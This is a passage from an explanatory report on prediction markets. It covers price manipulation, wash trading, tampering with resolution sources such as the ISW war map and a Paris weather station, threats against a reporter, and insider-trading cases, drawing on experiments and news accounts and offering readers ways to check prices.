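| Venezuela, 2024 | Declared result contradicted the tally sheets | Official information, though credible reporting "will also suffice" (Polymarket) | Paid on González on 6 August; Maduro kept office |
| Romania, 2024 | Court annulled the first round before the runoff | No runoff counts as a win for "another" person (Polymarket's later contract) | Paid on "another candidate"; Dan won a new election in 2025 |
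| Israel, 2026 | Neither bloc won a majority | First new person to assume the office (Kalshi's succession contract) | Still open on 6 December, with no new government |

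## Trades made to move the price

The December option in Polymarket's contract on an early Israeli election had hardly traded. In a market that small, one person with a few hundred dollars can probably set the price. Such a person is usually just betting on an opinion, whereas price manipulation is trading meant to move the price itself. Someone who buys UMA's tokens to sway a vote is trying to change the payout, but someone who only pushes the price doesn't affect it and normally expects to lose money.

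### What a higher price costs

Suppose a contract trades at 40 cents, and other traders are offering 5,000 Yes shares at each cent from 41 to 60. A buyer who wants to raise the price to 60 cents has to buy all 100,000 shares for $50,500. If the true chance of Yes is 40%, the shares will pay $40,000 on average, so his expected loss is $10,500.

Keeping the price at 60 cents costs more than getting it there. Traders who still think the chance is 40% can buy No shares at 40 cents and expect 60 cents back, a profit of 20 cents a share. If they want another 100,000 No shares, the manipulator has to buy 100,000 more Yes shares at 60 cents to hold the price. That adds $20,000 to his expected loss, for a total of $30,500. If he stops buying, their trades push the price back toward 40 cents.

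A trader who loses money moving a candidate's price may still think it well spent if other people act on the price. Donors give more readily to a candidate who seems to have a chance, volunteers keep working, and television segments about the odds give the campaign free publicity. In the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), its co-founder David Szakonyi calls such trading a possible form of "undeclared and unregulated financial support for a campaign".

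In 1916, Democrats accused their opponents of sending money to Wall Street to lengthen the odds against Woodrow Wilson. They thought the odds would influence farmers in upstate New York, according to *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006). One Democrat said farmers feared that Wilson's rival would win and people would find out they had voted for Wilson.

On the afternoon of Friday 15 October 2004, the Tradesports contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. The exchange confirmed that a single investor had made the trades. Rhode and Strumpf, who obtained the exchange's trading records, found that the price was statistically back to normal three minutes after the selling ended. A burst of selling on 13 September had cut the price by 13 points over 15 minutes, and that effect took about 45 minutes to disappear.

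The October selling failed to change what traders believed, but it may have been cheap publicity. The seller put in about $20,000, and Rhode and Strumpf estimate that he would have lost a little over 10% of it if he had bought the contracts back at once. The *Wall Street Journal*, which covered the episode, charged $200,000 for a full-page advertisement. Nobody established what the seller wanted, and an outsider can't tell from the trades alone. He may have been hedging a bet elsewhere or testing how much the market could absorb.

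### The argument that manipulators help

Hanson, who had the idea for the Pentagon's market, went further than saying that manipulation fails. He and the economist Ryan Oprea argued that people who try to distort a price make it more accurate on average. Their draft was titled *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), and the published version has the more cautious title *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009).

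Most traders in their model want only to make money, and they can spend effort on finding out the true chance of the event. One trader also has a target price, and his dissatisfaction grows with the square of the price's distance from it. The other traders know about him but are unsure of his target.

Suppose other traders have learned that the manipulator tends to push the price up by 5 cents. They treat a price of 45 cents as 40 and sell until it falls to 40, so the average size of his push has no effect. They can't allow for the unpredictable part, since this time he may push harder than usual or push the price down. To them that part looks like random error, and anyone who knows the true chance can profit from it. In the example above, the people who sell to the manipulator can expect to gain the $10,500 that he expects to lose. If it costs $3,000 to research the true chance, the research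 is now worth doing, which it would not have been without him. Greater uncertainty about his target can therefore lead to better-informed trading and a more accurate price.

In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains that a manipulator who buys does raise the price if everyone else's trades stay the same. But Hanson's claim is about the average over everything manipulators might want and everything traders might know, and he calls it a reasonable presumption, not a guarantee.

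The 2004 version assumes that traders are indifferent to risk and so will bet heavily whenever the odds favor them, but real traders have limited money and dislike large losses. The argument also depends on someone being able to discover the true chance by working at it, which is easier for a Senate race with twenty polls than for a secret negotiation, and on the expected profit being large enough to justify an evening's work. Even if prices are accurate on average across many markets, a single price quoted at one moment can be wrong, and the 2004 seller would have got his headline even if every other price that year had been perfect.

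### Laboratory markets

Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter tested price manipulation on volunteers in 2006. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes the experiment, which used an asset that would pay one of three amounts. The experimenters ruled out one wrong amount for half the traders and the other wrong amount for the rest, so the traders could identify the payout only by combining their information. In some sessions, certain traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median trading price, so they had a reason to push prices up. The other traders knew that these traders wanted higher prices and allowed for it, which made the manipulation ineffective.

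A later experiment, reported in Oprea, Porter and colleagues' *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added observers who watched the market without trading in it. The asset paid either 0 or 100, and each trader received a hint that was right two times out of three. Observers had to guess the asset's value from the trading alone. The manipulators received a target value unrelated to the true one and earned more when more observers guessed it. They tried to move the price, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate.

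Both experiments made manipulation rather unattractive. Manipulators bore their own trading losses, and since several of them shared the same goal, each did best by leaving the expensive trades to the others. Porter, who had worked on both, then ran an experiment with Deck and Lin that favored the manipulator as much as possible. Eight ordinary traders received hints as before. One manipulator knew the true value, held a third of all the money in the market, and lost nothing on bad trades. The experimenters paid her only for misleading the forecasters who were watching. She received $6.25 if they put half their money on the wrong outcome and $12.50 if they put all of it there.

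Pooling all eight hints gives the best estimate of the asset's value in each round. Without a manipulator, the average price had a correlation of 0.69 with this estimate, or 0.59 when the traders had more cash. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Average prices there stayed between 46 and 72 whatever the asset was worth, so they gave almost no information about its value.

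Deck and colleagues ran only one group of traders under each condition, so some of the difference may come from the particular people in each group. The traders also knew that a manipulator might be present, and suspicion alone can make people reluctant to trade on what they know. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that manipulators always help. Such manipulation requires someone who has a lot of money relative to the market and doesn't care about losing it, but in a small election contract that person needn't be wealthy.

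### Experiments on working markets

Researchers have also pushed prices in markets that other people were using. The oldest of these tests was run at racetracks, where the odds depend on how much is bet on each horse and bettors can cancel before the race. For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1996), Camerer bet $500 on a horse at a large track or $1,000 at a smaller one, then cancelled. He compared that horse with another that had similar odds and on which he had not bet. Because his own money had left the pool by the start, any remaining difference in the betting on the two horses had to come from other people's reactions.

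The odds moved visibly while the bets were in place, but the net effect on other people's betting was close to zero. The draft concluded that bettors had not mistaken the bets for information. The published version, Camerer (1998), instead suggests that some bettors followed the money and others did not, and that the two roughly cancelled out. If that is right, the net effect would not be close to zero in a market where more people follow than resist.

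In 2000, Rhode and Strumpf tested whether trades made without new information could move prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets. One of them made eleven rounds of trades, about ten days apart, and spent $3,116, roughly 2% of the money traded there on that year's presidential election. He used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones share index to choose which party to favor, so the trades contained no information about the race. To give any effect a good chance of lasting, he traded in the evening, when few people were watching and nobody could easily check for news.

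Half an hour after a trade, the winner-takes-all price had typically moved by 2.5 cents, compared with about half a cent in an ordinary hour. Half of the effect was gone within two hours, and all of it was gone within twelve.

Iowa also had the vote-share market, which depended on the same count of votes, so real news should have moved both. When he traded in just one of them, the price in the other hardly changed, evidently because other traders had not concluded that anything had happened to the candidates. When he traded in both at once, as someone with inside information would, the effect lasted about a day.

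For almost twenty years after this, economists commonly wrote that manipulation works only briefly. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), the largest test so far, contradicts them. It used Manifold, where users trade in the site's own currency. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned each of 817 markets to one of three groups. In one group they bought Yes until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bought No until it fell by 5, and they left the third alone.

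The average gap between the Yes and No groups fell from 10 points to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after sixty days. More than half the effect of a single meaningless trade therefore remained two months later. The markets were pushed up or down at random, so news about the events can't explain the gap.

The trades were small, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency to move by 5 points, and 200 units could buy a charity donation of $2. On average, 27 people had traded in each market. Manifold users may care less about being right than people with dollars at stake, so the researchers repeated the test on 110 markets in a second currency that users could exchange for dollars. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices did not recover noticeably faster with real money at stake. Among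 markets that had traded in the past day, about 43% of the effect disappeared within the week, compared with 51% for similar markets in the main test.

### Why some pushes last

Traders undo a push only as far as they disagree with it and can afford to act. Rasooly and Rozzi describe this with a simple formula. A trader who privately puts the chance at π and sees a price p ends up believing

λp + (1 − λ)π

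where λ, between 0 and 1, is how much she learns from the price. Suppose she thought 40%, somebody pushes the price to 45%, and λ is 0.2. She now believes 41%, and will sell a little less eagerly than before. If λ is 1, she accepts the new price completely and nothing pushes it back.

But a push can last even without learning. In the researchers' basic simulation, eleven traders with fixed beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100% undid only about 40% of a 5-point push. Each sold some shares to profit from the higher price, but nobody wanted to risk enough to bring it all the way down.

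The field results fit this account. The table shows how much of the price change caused by the trades had faded after a week, by type of Manifold market.

| Feature of the market | Faded where present or above the median | Faded otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had traded in the past 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| The forecasting site Metaculus had the same question | 47% | 23% |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
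| Total volume | 31% | 19% |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% |

Only the difference in the top row is statistically significant at the usual threshold, though all five are in the same direction. The Metaculus row suggests that traders resist a false price better when they have another source of information. That would also help explain Camerer's result, since racetrack bettors see many similar races and can check the horses' past results.

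The size of a push also matters. A 5-point move looks like an honest opinion, while a 44-point collapse without news looks like a mistake or a stunt, and traders rush to profit from it. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that medium-sized pushes have the most lasting effect, because tiny ones hardly matter and traders don't believe huge ones. Their pushes were all the same size, so they did not test this.

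The older experiments may also have missed real effects. Iowa's winner-takes-all price moved by 3.8 cents on an ordinary day, so eleven trades were too few to detect a lasting change of half a cent. With 817 markets, the ordinary movements average out and small differences can be detected. The two results are compatible, because the Iowa result rules out a large lasting effect in a market with about a thousand active traders, and the Manifold result shows a moderate one in markets with a few dozen.

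It is still unclear how the largest contracts respond to such trades. Rasooly and Rozzi think a price change of a given size could last longer there, because it costs more to reverse and because an expensive trade seems more likely to come from someone well informed. Kalshi has offered evidence to the contrary. It told NPR that a trader had put more than a million dollars on Spencer Pratt, a Republican, in a market on the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary, and that the odds moved for only nine seconds, according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*. That is a single case, chosen by a company with an interest in the answer. The quick reversal also shows only that other traders disagreed with the buyer, not that the price was accurate. Before the primary, the odds still favored Pratt to reach the general election, and he lost.

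### Partisans and big bettors

The best-known suspected case was on Intrade during the 2012 presidential campaign, in the exchange's last weeks of serving Americans. The economists David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi later studied Intrade's trading records for the final two weeks of the campaign. They found that a single trader had placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney and lost nearly $4 million when Barack Obama won. Romney's price was higher on Intrade than on Betfair throughout those two weeks. The gap lasted for days, whereas the 2004 price recovered in minutes, possibly because the trader kept buying.

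Rasooly and Rozzi call this an apparent attempt at manipulation, but the motive is uncertain. The pattern fits a rich supporter who wanted Romney to look competitive, and four million dollars was little compared with what the two campaigns spent on television. It also fits someone who stubbornly believed Romney would win, or an investor whose other holdings would have lost value if he did.

In October 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that about $30 million in bets on Trump had moved Polymarket's price. Many people assumed that a supporter was trying to make Trump's chances look better. Polymarket investigated and said that one French national with a background in finance controlled the accounts that placed the bets. It found no sign of manipulation and concluded that he was betting on his own view of the race.

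Polymarket had an interest in that conclusion, but other evidence supports it. The trader told the *Journal* that he wanted to make money and that he had paid for polls asking people how they thought their neighbors would vote. He had also begun by splitting his purchases into small amounts, which helps a trader buy before the price rises. A manipulator wants the price to rise, so he would have no reason to do this. Trump's victory earned the trader tens of millions of dollars. That doesn't prove his motive, since a manipulator can be lucky, but the private polls and small purchases are hard to explain unless he was trying to profit.

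His trades still meant that Polymarket's price that October largely reflected one man's reading of his own polls, not the combined judgement of thousands of people that some readers took it for. He turned out to be right, but nobody could have known that from the price.

New York's betting markets have the longest record of such suspicions. Rhode and Strumpf searched newspapers from the 1880s to the 1940s and found 46 accusations of manipulation. In presidential races, an accusation against Democrats coincided with a jump of about 12 cents in their candidate's price, which fell back sharply two days later. Accusations against Republicans coincided with a 2-cent move that reversed the next day. When they included races for governor and mayor, the prices that Democrats had allegedly raised were still above their earlier level after five days. They could not tell which of the accusations were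 true, but the slower recovery in local races fits the Manifold results, because fewer people follow local races.

### Trading with oneself

Of those 46 accusations, 27 concerned two cheaper tricks, bluffs and wash bets. In a bluff, a bettor loudly offered odds and withdrew the offer when somebody accepted. In a wash bet, two friends bet with each other at odds of their choosing so that newspapers would print those odds. Rhode and Strumpf found that neither trick had a meaningful effect on prices.

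Wash trading on a modern exchange mostly distorts volume. Suppose someone sells 10,000 shares at 60 cents from one of their wallets to another, then sells them back at the same price. The exchange records 20,000 shares of trading, but the owner has the same shares and money as before, less any fees.

A team at Columbia University that included Sethi looked for this pattern in Polymarket's blockchain records. They searched for groups of wallets that quickly closed the positions they opened and traded mainly with other wallets that did the same, whereas ordinary traders deal with many strangers and often hold shares until the contract resolves. In 2025 they estimated that about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over the previous three years was probably wash trading, with a peak of nearly 60% in December 2024. The motive probably had little to do with elections, since Polymarket charged no fees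 on most trades and many users hoped it would one day give free tokens to its most active accounts.

The estimate depends on the method, because two programs that trade with each other all day could look much like one person trading between two wallets. But even if the true amount were half the estimate, Polymarket's volume would be an unreliable guide to the number of people whose trades support a price.

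### The fake poll of August 2026

People can also move a price by deceiving traders instead of outbidding them. In August 2026 a fictitious company called Median Strategies published polls on the Los Angeles mayoral race and on elections in Wisconsin and Nevada. A 21-year-old man had invented the numbers for what he called "a short-term social experiment". Several news organisations reported the figures, and Los Angeles's mayor, Karen Bass, promoted the poll that put her ahead.

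Many people immediately suspected a scheme to profit on prediction markets. According to Michigan Public, Kalshi found that he had an account but had not bet on any of the races, and a Polymarket employee said he did not seem to have an account there. The Polymarket finding is weaker than Kalshi's because Polymarket's international exchange lets people trade anonymously.

Kalshi's spokesman, Jack Such, called election markets "a filter for misinformation", saying that prices had barely reacted while newsrooms and campaigns believed the poll was real. There is some independent support for this. In October 2024 people traded $44 million on Polymarket over whom an HBO documentary would name as Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unknown inventor. *SoK* lists twelve pieces of evidence that appeared over four days. Four were fake, including doctored closing credits and a supposedly leaked email from an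 executive. Traders largely ignored the fakes, while prices moved on the true reports.

That market had many traders looking for clues about a single question, and it was chosen as an illustration. A fake poll of a House district that nobody else has polled would meet much less resistance. A flat price is also ambiguous, because traders may have doubted the Los Angeles poll or it may have matched what they already thought.

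### How thin the midterm markets were

The theory and the experiments both suggest that manipulation is easiest where few people trade, and most contracts on the 2026 congressional elections were thinly traded. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) counted 7,466 congressional contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket's two exchanges on 10 August, sixteen times as many as in the whole 2024 cycle. All but 10 of the 470 seats had drawn at least one bet.

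Of these markets, 87% had a volume below $10,000. The researchers calculated that a $100 purchase would move the price by 5 cents or more in 69% of the low-volume markets that had standing offers to trade. In the example at the start of this section, moving the price from 40 to 45 cents costs $10,750.

Trading was concentrated in a few well-known races. Fifty races accounted for 95% of the congressional volume on Kalshi and 75% on Polymarket. If the group's August and September counts cover the same things, the number of markets grew faster than the volume traded, and the average volume per market fell from about $17,800 to about $10,500 as the election approached.

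On Polymarket's international exchange, 80% of the congressional markets had 100 wallets or fewer. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective reported that only ten markets had reached 1,000, about the number of people in a typical poll. Unlike traders, poll respondents are also deliberately chosen as a sample of voters. The busiest 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of the volume, and ten wallets accounted for 17%. Those ten had bet on 426 of the 470 seats.

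None of this shows that anyone manipulated a midterm market. Wallets that bet on nearly every seat are more likely to belong to professional traders or their software than to partisans, and such traders may well be the people who correct false prices. But the figures do show that manipulation would have cost little. For less than the price of a box of yard signs, a campaign could have pushed up its candidate's price in an obscure district and posted a chart of the candidate "surging."

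### What a reader can check

Trading volume is easy to find, but it can mislead. Wash trades inflate it, and Polymarket's totals count both sides of each trade, as the Anti-Corruption Data Collective notes, while Kalshi's count only one. A low figure is still informative, because nobody has a reason to make a market look inactive. When volume is below $10,000, the price is best read as the opinion of a few people.

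Depth, the number of shares on offer near the current price, is more informative about manipulation. Both exchanges display the standing offers, so a reader can add up the cost of moving the price by 5 cents in a minute. The offers can also be better evidence than the latest trade. Deck and colleagues found that their manipulators mainly affected the trades, while the offers still held information about the true value. If the last trade was at 60 cents but people are offering to buy at 41 and to sell at 44, the market's price is nearer 42.

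Outsiders can see whether a few wallets hold most of a position only on Polymarket, where blockchain records show each wallet's holdings. A dominant buyer isn't necessarily a manipulator, as the French trader showed, but the price then comes from that buyer rather than the crowd, so it matters what the buyer might know.

When a price moves suddenly without news and returns to its old level within hours, the usual cause is a large trade that didn't change other traders' estimates. The price before and after the move is then the one to quote. If the price doesn't return, the buyer may have known something. In a quiet market, as on Manifold, nobody may have traded against the move yet.

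The strongest check is to compare a price with those on other exchanges and in related contracts. Romney's price on Intrade stood out because Betfair's was different, and Iowa's vote-share market did not move when someone pushed the price in a related one. Small gaps between exchanges are normal, but if contracts with the same rules differ by 10 cents on a day without news, at least one price is wrong, and it is more likely the one with fewer shares on offer.

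## Tampering with the event or its source, and trading on inside knowledge

A trader who only moves the price doesn't change the payout, so other traders can profit by trading against them. They can't do this against someone who causes the event or alters the record that decides the contract. Both kinds of tampering make the market less useful as evidence. People also describe trading on private knowledge as manipulation, but it usually moves the price toward the truth and raises different objections.

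### Making the event happen

Contracts on what somebody will say are the easiest to tamper with. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by jokingly reading out words that people had bet on hearing, such as "staking" and "Web3". He said he had been following the market. Yes was the correct answer because he said the words, but people who had bet on No lost their money, and anyone who took the result as evidence of what Coinbase's managers wanted to discuss would have been misled.

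Elections are harder to tamper with in this way. In *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers* (Levy, 2026), the Columbia law professor Joshua Mitts describes a candidate in a small race who encourages supporters to buy contracts on her. A supporter with 100 contracts bought at 30 cents would gain $70 if she won, which might motivate him to vote. Mitts calls the idea somewhat abstract, because the incentive would have to be large enough to work. The incentive is also weaker than it looks, because if she wins, the supporter collects the $70 whether or not he voted. A candidate who bets against herself is a simpler danger, because she can guarantee that she wins the bet by dropping out.

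### The map of Myrnohrad

In November 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Russia would capture a road junction in Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the end of 15 November. The source for settling it was the online war map of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. According to Struct's copy of the rules, the contract paid holders of Yes shares if any part of the junction was red on that map by the deadline, even if Russia lost the junction afterward.

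Someone at the institute then colored the junction red, although nothing suggested that Russian troops had advanced there. The contract paid out on Yes, and the change was gone by the next morning. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that some buyers stood to make as much as 33,000% on their money, which implies they paid about a third of a cent per contract. Ukraine was still fighting for the town when the article appeared, so Polymarket's record of the battle is wrong.

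The Institute for the Study of War confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and apologised in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), which did not mention betting. The next day, it removed a researcher's name from its website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that the researcher had lost his job, but the institute did not confirm this. Nobody has shown publicly that whoever made the edit had a bet on it or knew someone who did.

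Sources disagree on when the edit was made and how much money was at stake. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the edit just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in Washington. The institute dates it to the night of 15–16 November, at least half a day later, and an edit made after midnight would have missed the deadline. Responsible Statecraft gives the amount at stake as $1.3 million, while Struct shows $289,000 for the junction contract, so the larger figure may include other contracts on the town.

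The rules excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map." An edit that the institute disowned and deleted within a day looks like such an error, so there was a good case for No. But someone who looked at the map while the junction was red couldn't have known that the change was temporary. Waiting a day before accepting the map would have avoided the mistake. The institute now posts a note while its staff are editing and another when the day's map is final, so contracts can be written to wait for the final map. It says it does not consent to the use of its maps to settle bets.

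Some traders suspect an earlier case of tampering. On 29 October, shortly before a contract resolved, the institute's map showed Russia holding a railway in the city of Kupiansk, while two rival maps did not. The evidence here is much weaker, because mapmakers often disagree about a front line and the institute has not withdrawn that change.

### Threats to a reporter

On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile landed in a forested area outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, without injuring anyone. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported this in a short entry on the paper's live blog. People had bet more than $14 million on a Polymarket contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Its rules excluded missiles that Israel intercepted, even if the debris landed on Israeli territory, so people who had bet on No would win only if the explosion had come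 from debris.

*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes what followed. Strangers emailed Fabian to ask for a "correction", and one circulated a forged reply in which he appeared to agree that the missile had been intercepted. Another journalist's acquaintance offered him a share of the winnings if he persuaded Fabian to change the report. Then a man calling himself Haim sent Fabian messages that mentioned his parents and siblings, claimed that the report would cost Haim and others $900,000, and counted down the minutes left to change it.

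Fabian was frightened enough to consider revising the report, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but he left it unchanged and went to the police. He had good grounds for the report, since the Israeli military had told him that a warhead had landed, and footage showed an explosion far larger than falling debris would normally cause. Polymarket condemned the threats, said it had banned the accounts involved, and promised to pass their details to the authorities.

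The pressure failed, so the report remained good evidence. But the case shows a weakness in rules that rely on news coverage. When few reporters cover a minor incident, one sentence on a live blog may decide who wins millions of dollars, and its author may not know the contract exists. A reporter who gave in would also have misled readers who had never heard of Polymarket. The forged email was an easier attack because it needed to fool only the people judging the contract.

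### Two warm evenings in Paris

Polymarket lists contracts on the highest temperature in Paris each day. Until April 2026 it took the figure from the weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April, readings there suddenly jumped by 4°C and 5°C, each time setting the day's high. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that people bet about $1.4 million on the two days combined, and that betting on each was more than double the usual daily amount that month.

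In the second, stranger jump, the temperature rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, after it had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and begun to fall. Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time. Heating the air around the sensor would produce both changes. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the day's high would not be 18°C.

Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. It told DL News that the complaint was based on both "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and the data. Physical signs on an instrument are stronger evidence of tampering than the betting pattern alone, but the complaint is still an allegation.

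On 19 April Polymarket switched to readings from another Paris airport, Le Bourget. This reduced the incentive to tamper with the Charles de Gaulle station, but the contract still depended on a single station. If it used the middle reading of three stations, a cheat would have to tamper with two of them. Tampering also harms people outside the market, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the airport's readings for takeoffs and landings.

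Kalshi also has a growing weather business, and in August 2026 it agreed to use the Weather Company's data to verify some of its weather contracts. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co. on Markets* (Gil, 2026) notes that such markets are much harder to trade on with inside knowledge, since nobody decides the weather in advance. But the Paris readings suggest that they can still be easy to tamper with when the payout depends on one exposed instrument.

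### Ten seconds of bitcoin trading

Traders can sometimes tamper with a record without having access to it. One of Polymarket's "up or down" contracts covers five minutes of bitcoin trading. A trader who has bet on Up can buy bitcoin in the last few seconds and push its price above where it started. Moving the price changes the payout here because the contract settles on the price of bitcoin.

In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for such purchases on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The contract settles on Chainlink's average price across exchanges, but Binance's price stays very close to it. They compared trading from July to early October 2025, before Polymarket had launched any of these short contracts, with trading in the eight weeks after the five-minute version opened on 12 February 2026. They divided every five-minute window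 into 30 ten-second slices and measured net buying or selling in each.

After the contract was introduced, net flow in the last ten seconds, relative to the rest of the window, was about 50% larger than before. The jump was about 3.9 times as large in windows where Polymarket's traders still considered the outcome close to even as in other windows. In these close windows, Bitcoin's price reversed about a quarter of its last-second move within the next ten seconds, compared with about a tenth in the rest. Price moves caused by real news usually last, so this pattern suggests that people were trading to influence the contract.

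A small market could distort a large one because the manipulator needs to overpower only the last few seconds of trading, and bitcoin's price typically moves by less than a tenth of one percent in five minutes. In a typical window, people traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance. The researchers labelled a window as manipulated if its final ten seconds were among the most lopsided tenth. These windows were more common at night and on weekends, when it takes less money to move the price.

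The next table shows how often the underdog, the side Polymarket's traders considered less likely, won. The "burst" columns cover windows in which heavy last-second trading favored the underdog. Prices are from ten seconds before the window's end in the first period and one minute before it in the second.

| Price of the favored side | Feb–Apr, ordinary windows | Feb–Apr, burst for the underdog | Aug–Oct, ordinary windows | Aug–Oct, burst for the underdog |
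|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41.4% | 65.4% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| 60–70 cents | 29.1% | 68.3% | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| 70–80 cents | 17.7% | 54.3% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| 80–90 cents | 8.7% | 54.4% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| 90 cents or more | 1.0% | 34.2% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

In the bottom row, a trader would pay $800 for 10,000 underdog contracts at 8 cents each. If a push succeeded 34% of the time, the contracts would pay $3,400 on average, so he would profit on average if he lost less than $2,600 on the bitcoin trades.

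Between the two periods Polymarket changed how it settles the contract. The researchers had posted a first version of their paper on 30 June 2026, Bloomberg reported it on 15 July, and Polymarket announced the change on 30 July. On 7 August it replaced single snapshots of bitcoin's price with 30-second averages, which it lengthened to 60 seconds on 14 August. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the final figure a sixth as much as before. After the change, the bursts no longer helped the underdog, and the extra trading in close windows disappeared.

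The win rates alone are not conclusive, because real news in the last ten seconds would also cause a burst of trading and change the winner, and an average would dampen the effect of news as well as that of a push. The trading on Binance is better evidence. The extra activity in close windows began with the contract, partly reversed within seconds, and ended when Polymarket introduced the averages, whereas bitcoin news would have kept arriving.

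The researchers also considered an innocent explanation, that professional traders who had sold contracts on Polymarket were buying bitcoin to protect themselves. They rejected it because such traders would normally buy gradually as their risk grows, and because a contract priced above 90 cents barely responds to small moves in bitcoin, so its seller has little need for that protection.

The estimate of who gained is weaker. The researchers classed 821 of about 243,000 wallets as manipulators because each had traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them. These wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and roughly broke even in the others. But choosing wallets for their profits also picks out lucky traders, who would show the same pattern, so the $8.2 million may be too high. The estimate that ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in those windows depends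 on the same classification.

Longer contracts are also safer. For Polymarket's fifteen-minute version, which used the same kind of price, the jump in the final ten seconds was only about 7%. Over a longer contract, Bitcoin has more time to move away from its starting price, so a push of a given size is less likely to change the winner. Elections and wars don't settle on a traded price, but for the same reason a source is safer if it covers many observations instead of one instant.

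### Bets on the capture of Maduro

Prosecutors say Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a Special Forces master sergeant, helped plan the January 2026 raid in which American forces seized Nicolás Maduro. They say he bought Polymarket contracts on Maduro's ouster before the raid and turned $33,934 into more than $400,000. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) lists charges including theft of non-public government information, unlawful use of confidential government information for personal gain, commodities fraud and wire fraud. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and faced jury selection in Manhattan on 7 December.

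Van Dyke asked the judge to dismiss the case, and ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026) reports that prosecutors opposed the request in August. According to *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026), one legal question remaining for the trial was whether the contracts were "swaps", a category that federal commodities law covers. A conviction for commodities fraud may depend on the answer.

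If the prosecutors' figures are right and he held his contracts to the end, he paid less than 9 cents each on average, so he must have done most of his buying while traders still considered Maduro's removal very unlikely. Someone reading the price at that point would have learned little from the buying of a person with direct knowledge.

In November 2025 Responsible Statecraft quoted a writer for *Forbes* who called the legal consequences of insider trading on prediction markets "virtually non-existent". But in February 2026 Israeli prosecutors indicted a military reservist and a civilian for using classified information to bet ahead of the June 2025 war with Iran, according to Fabian. A KPMG employee reportedly faced charges in September over Polymarket bets on companies the firm audits (Tupikova, 2026).

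### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

In *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966), the law professor Henry Manne made an economic case for allowing insider trading, arguing that insiders' purchases move a share's price toward its real value sooner than a company announcement would. The argument seems even stronger for prediction markets, since people value their prices mainly as forecasts. If nobody with private knowledge may trade, prices can reflect only public information. People don't object to private knowledge as such. The French trader who paid for his own polls in 2024 knew something other traders didn't, and prediction markets are supposed to reward that kind of research.

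The objection to insider trading is that other traders lose what the insider wins. A model that Dai and colleagues use for ordinary bitcoin trading shows how. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and one trader in ten knows the outcome, while the others buy or sell at random. After seeing someone buy, a professional dealer should put the chance at 55%, because an insider buys only when the answer is Yes. The dealer therefore sells at 55 cents and, by the same reasoning, buys at 45. Traders without inside knowledge lose 5 cents a contract on average. If three traders in ten were insiders, the loss would be 15 cents. Ordinary traders may then leave, and without them insiders have nobody to trade with and the price stops becoming more accurate.

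In the same model, the price improves only gradually. If one trader in ten is an insider, each purchase multiplies the odds of Yes by about 1.2 (1.1 ÷ 0.9), so a price of 8 cents would need about twelve more purchases than sales to reach 50 cents. An insider who wants to keep buying at a low price has a reason to spread out or disguise his orders, so the public may learn what he knows only shortly before the event, or after it.

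Some secrets should also stay out of market prices. If the contracts on Maduro had risen to 60 cents the night before the raid, his guards could have seen the warning too. An official who holds contracts also has a reason to favor the decision that pays him, so inside trading can lead him to help cause the event. These objections are strongest for soldiers, judges and candidates, who owe a duty to someone else and can influence the outcome, and much weaker for independent researchers who trade on their own analysis.

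US commodities law similarly allows a grain company to trade on what it knows about its own crop, but bars people from trading on information they have stolen or used in breach of a duty. Since 2010 it has also specifically barred federal employees from trading on confidential government information.

### How exchanges and officials police it

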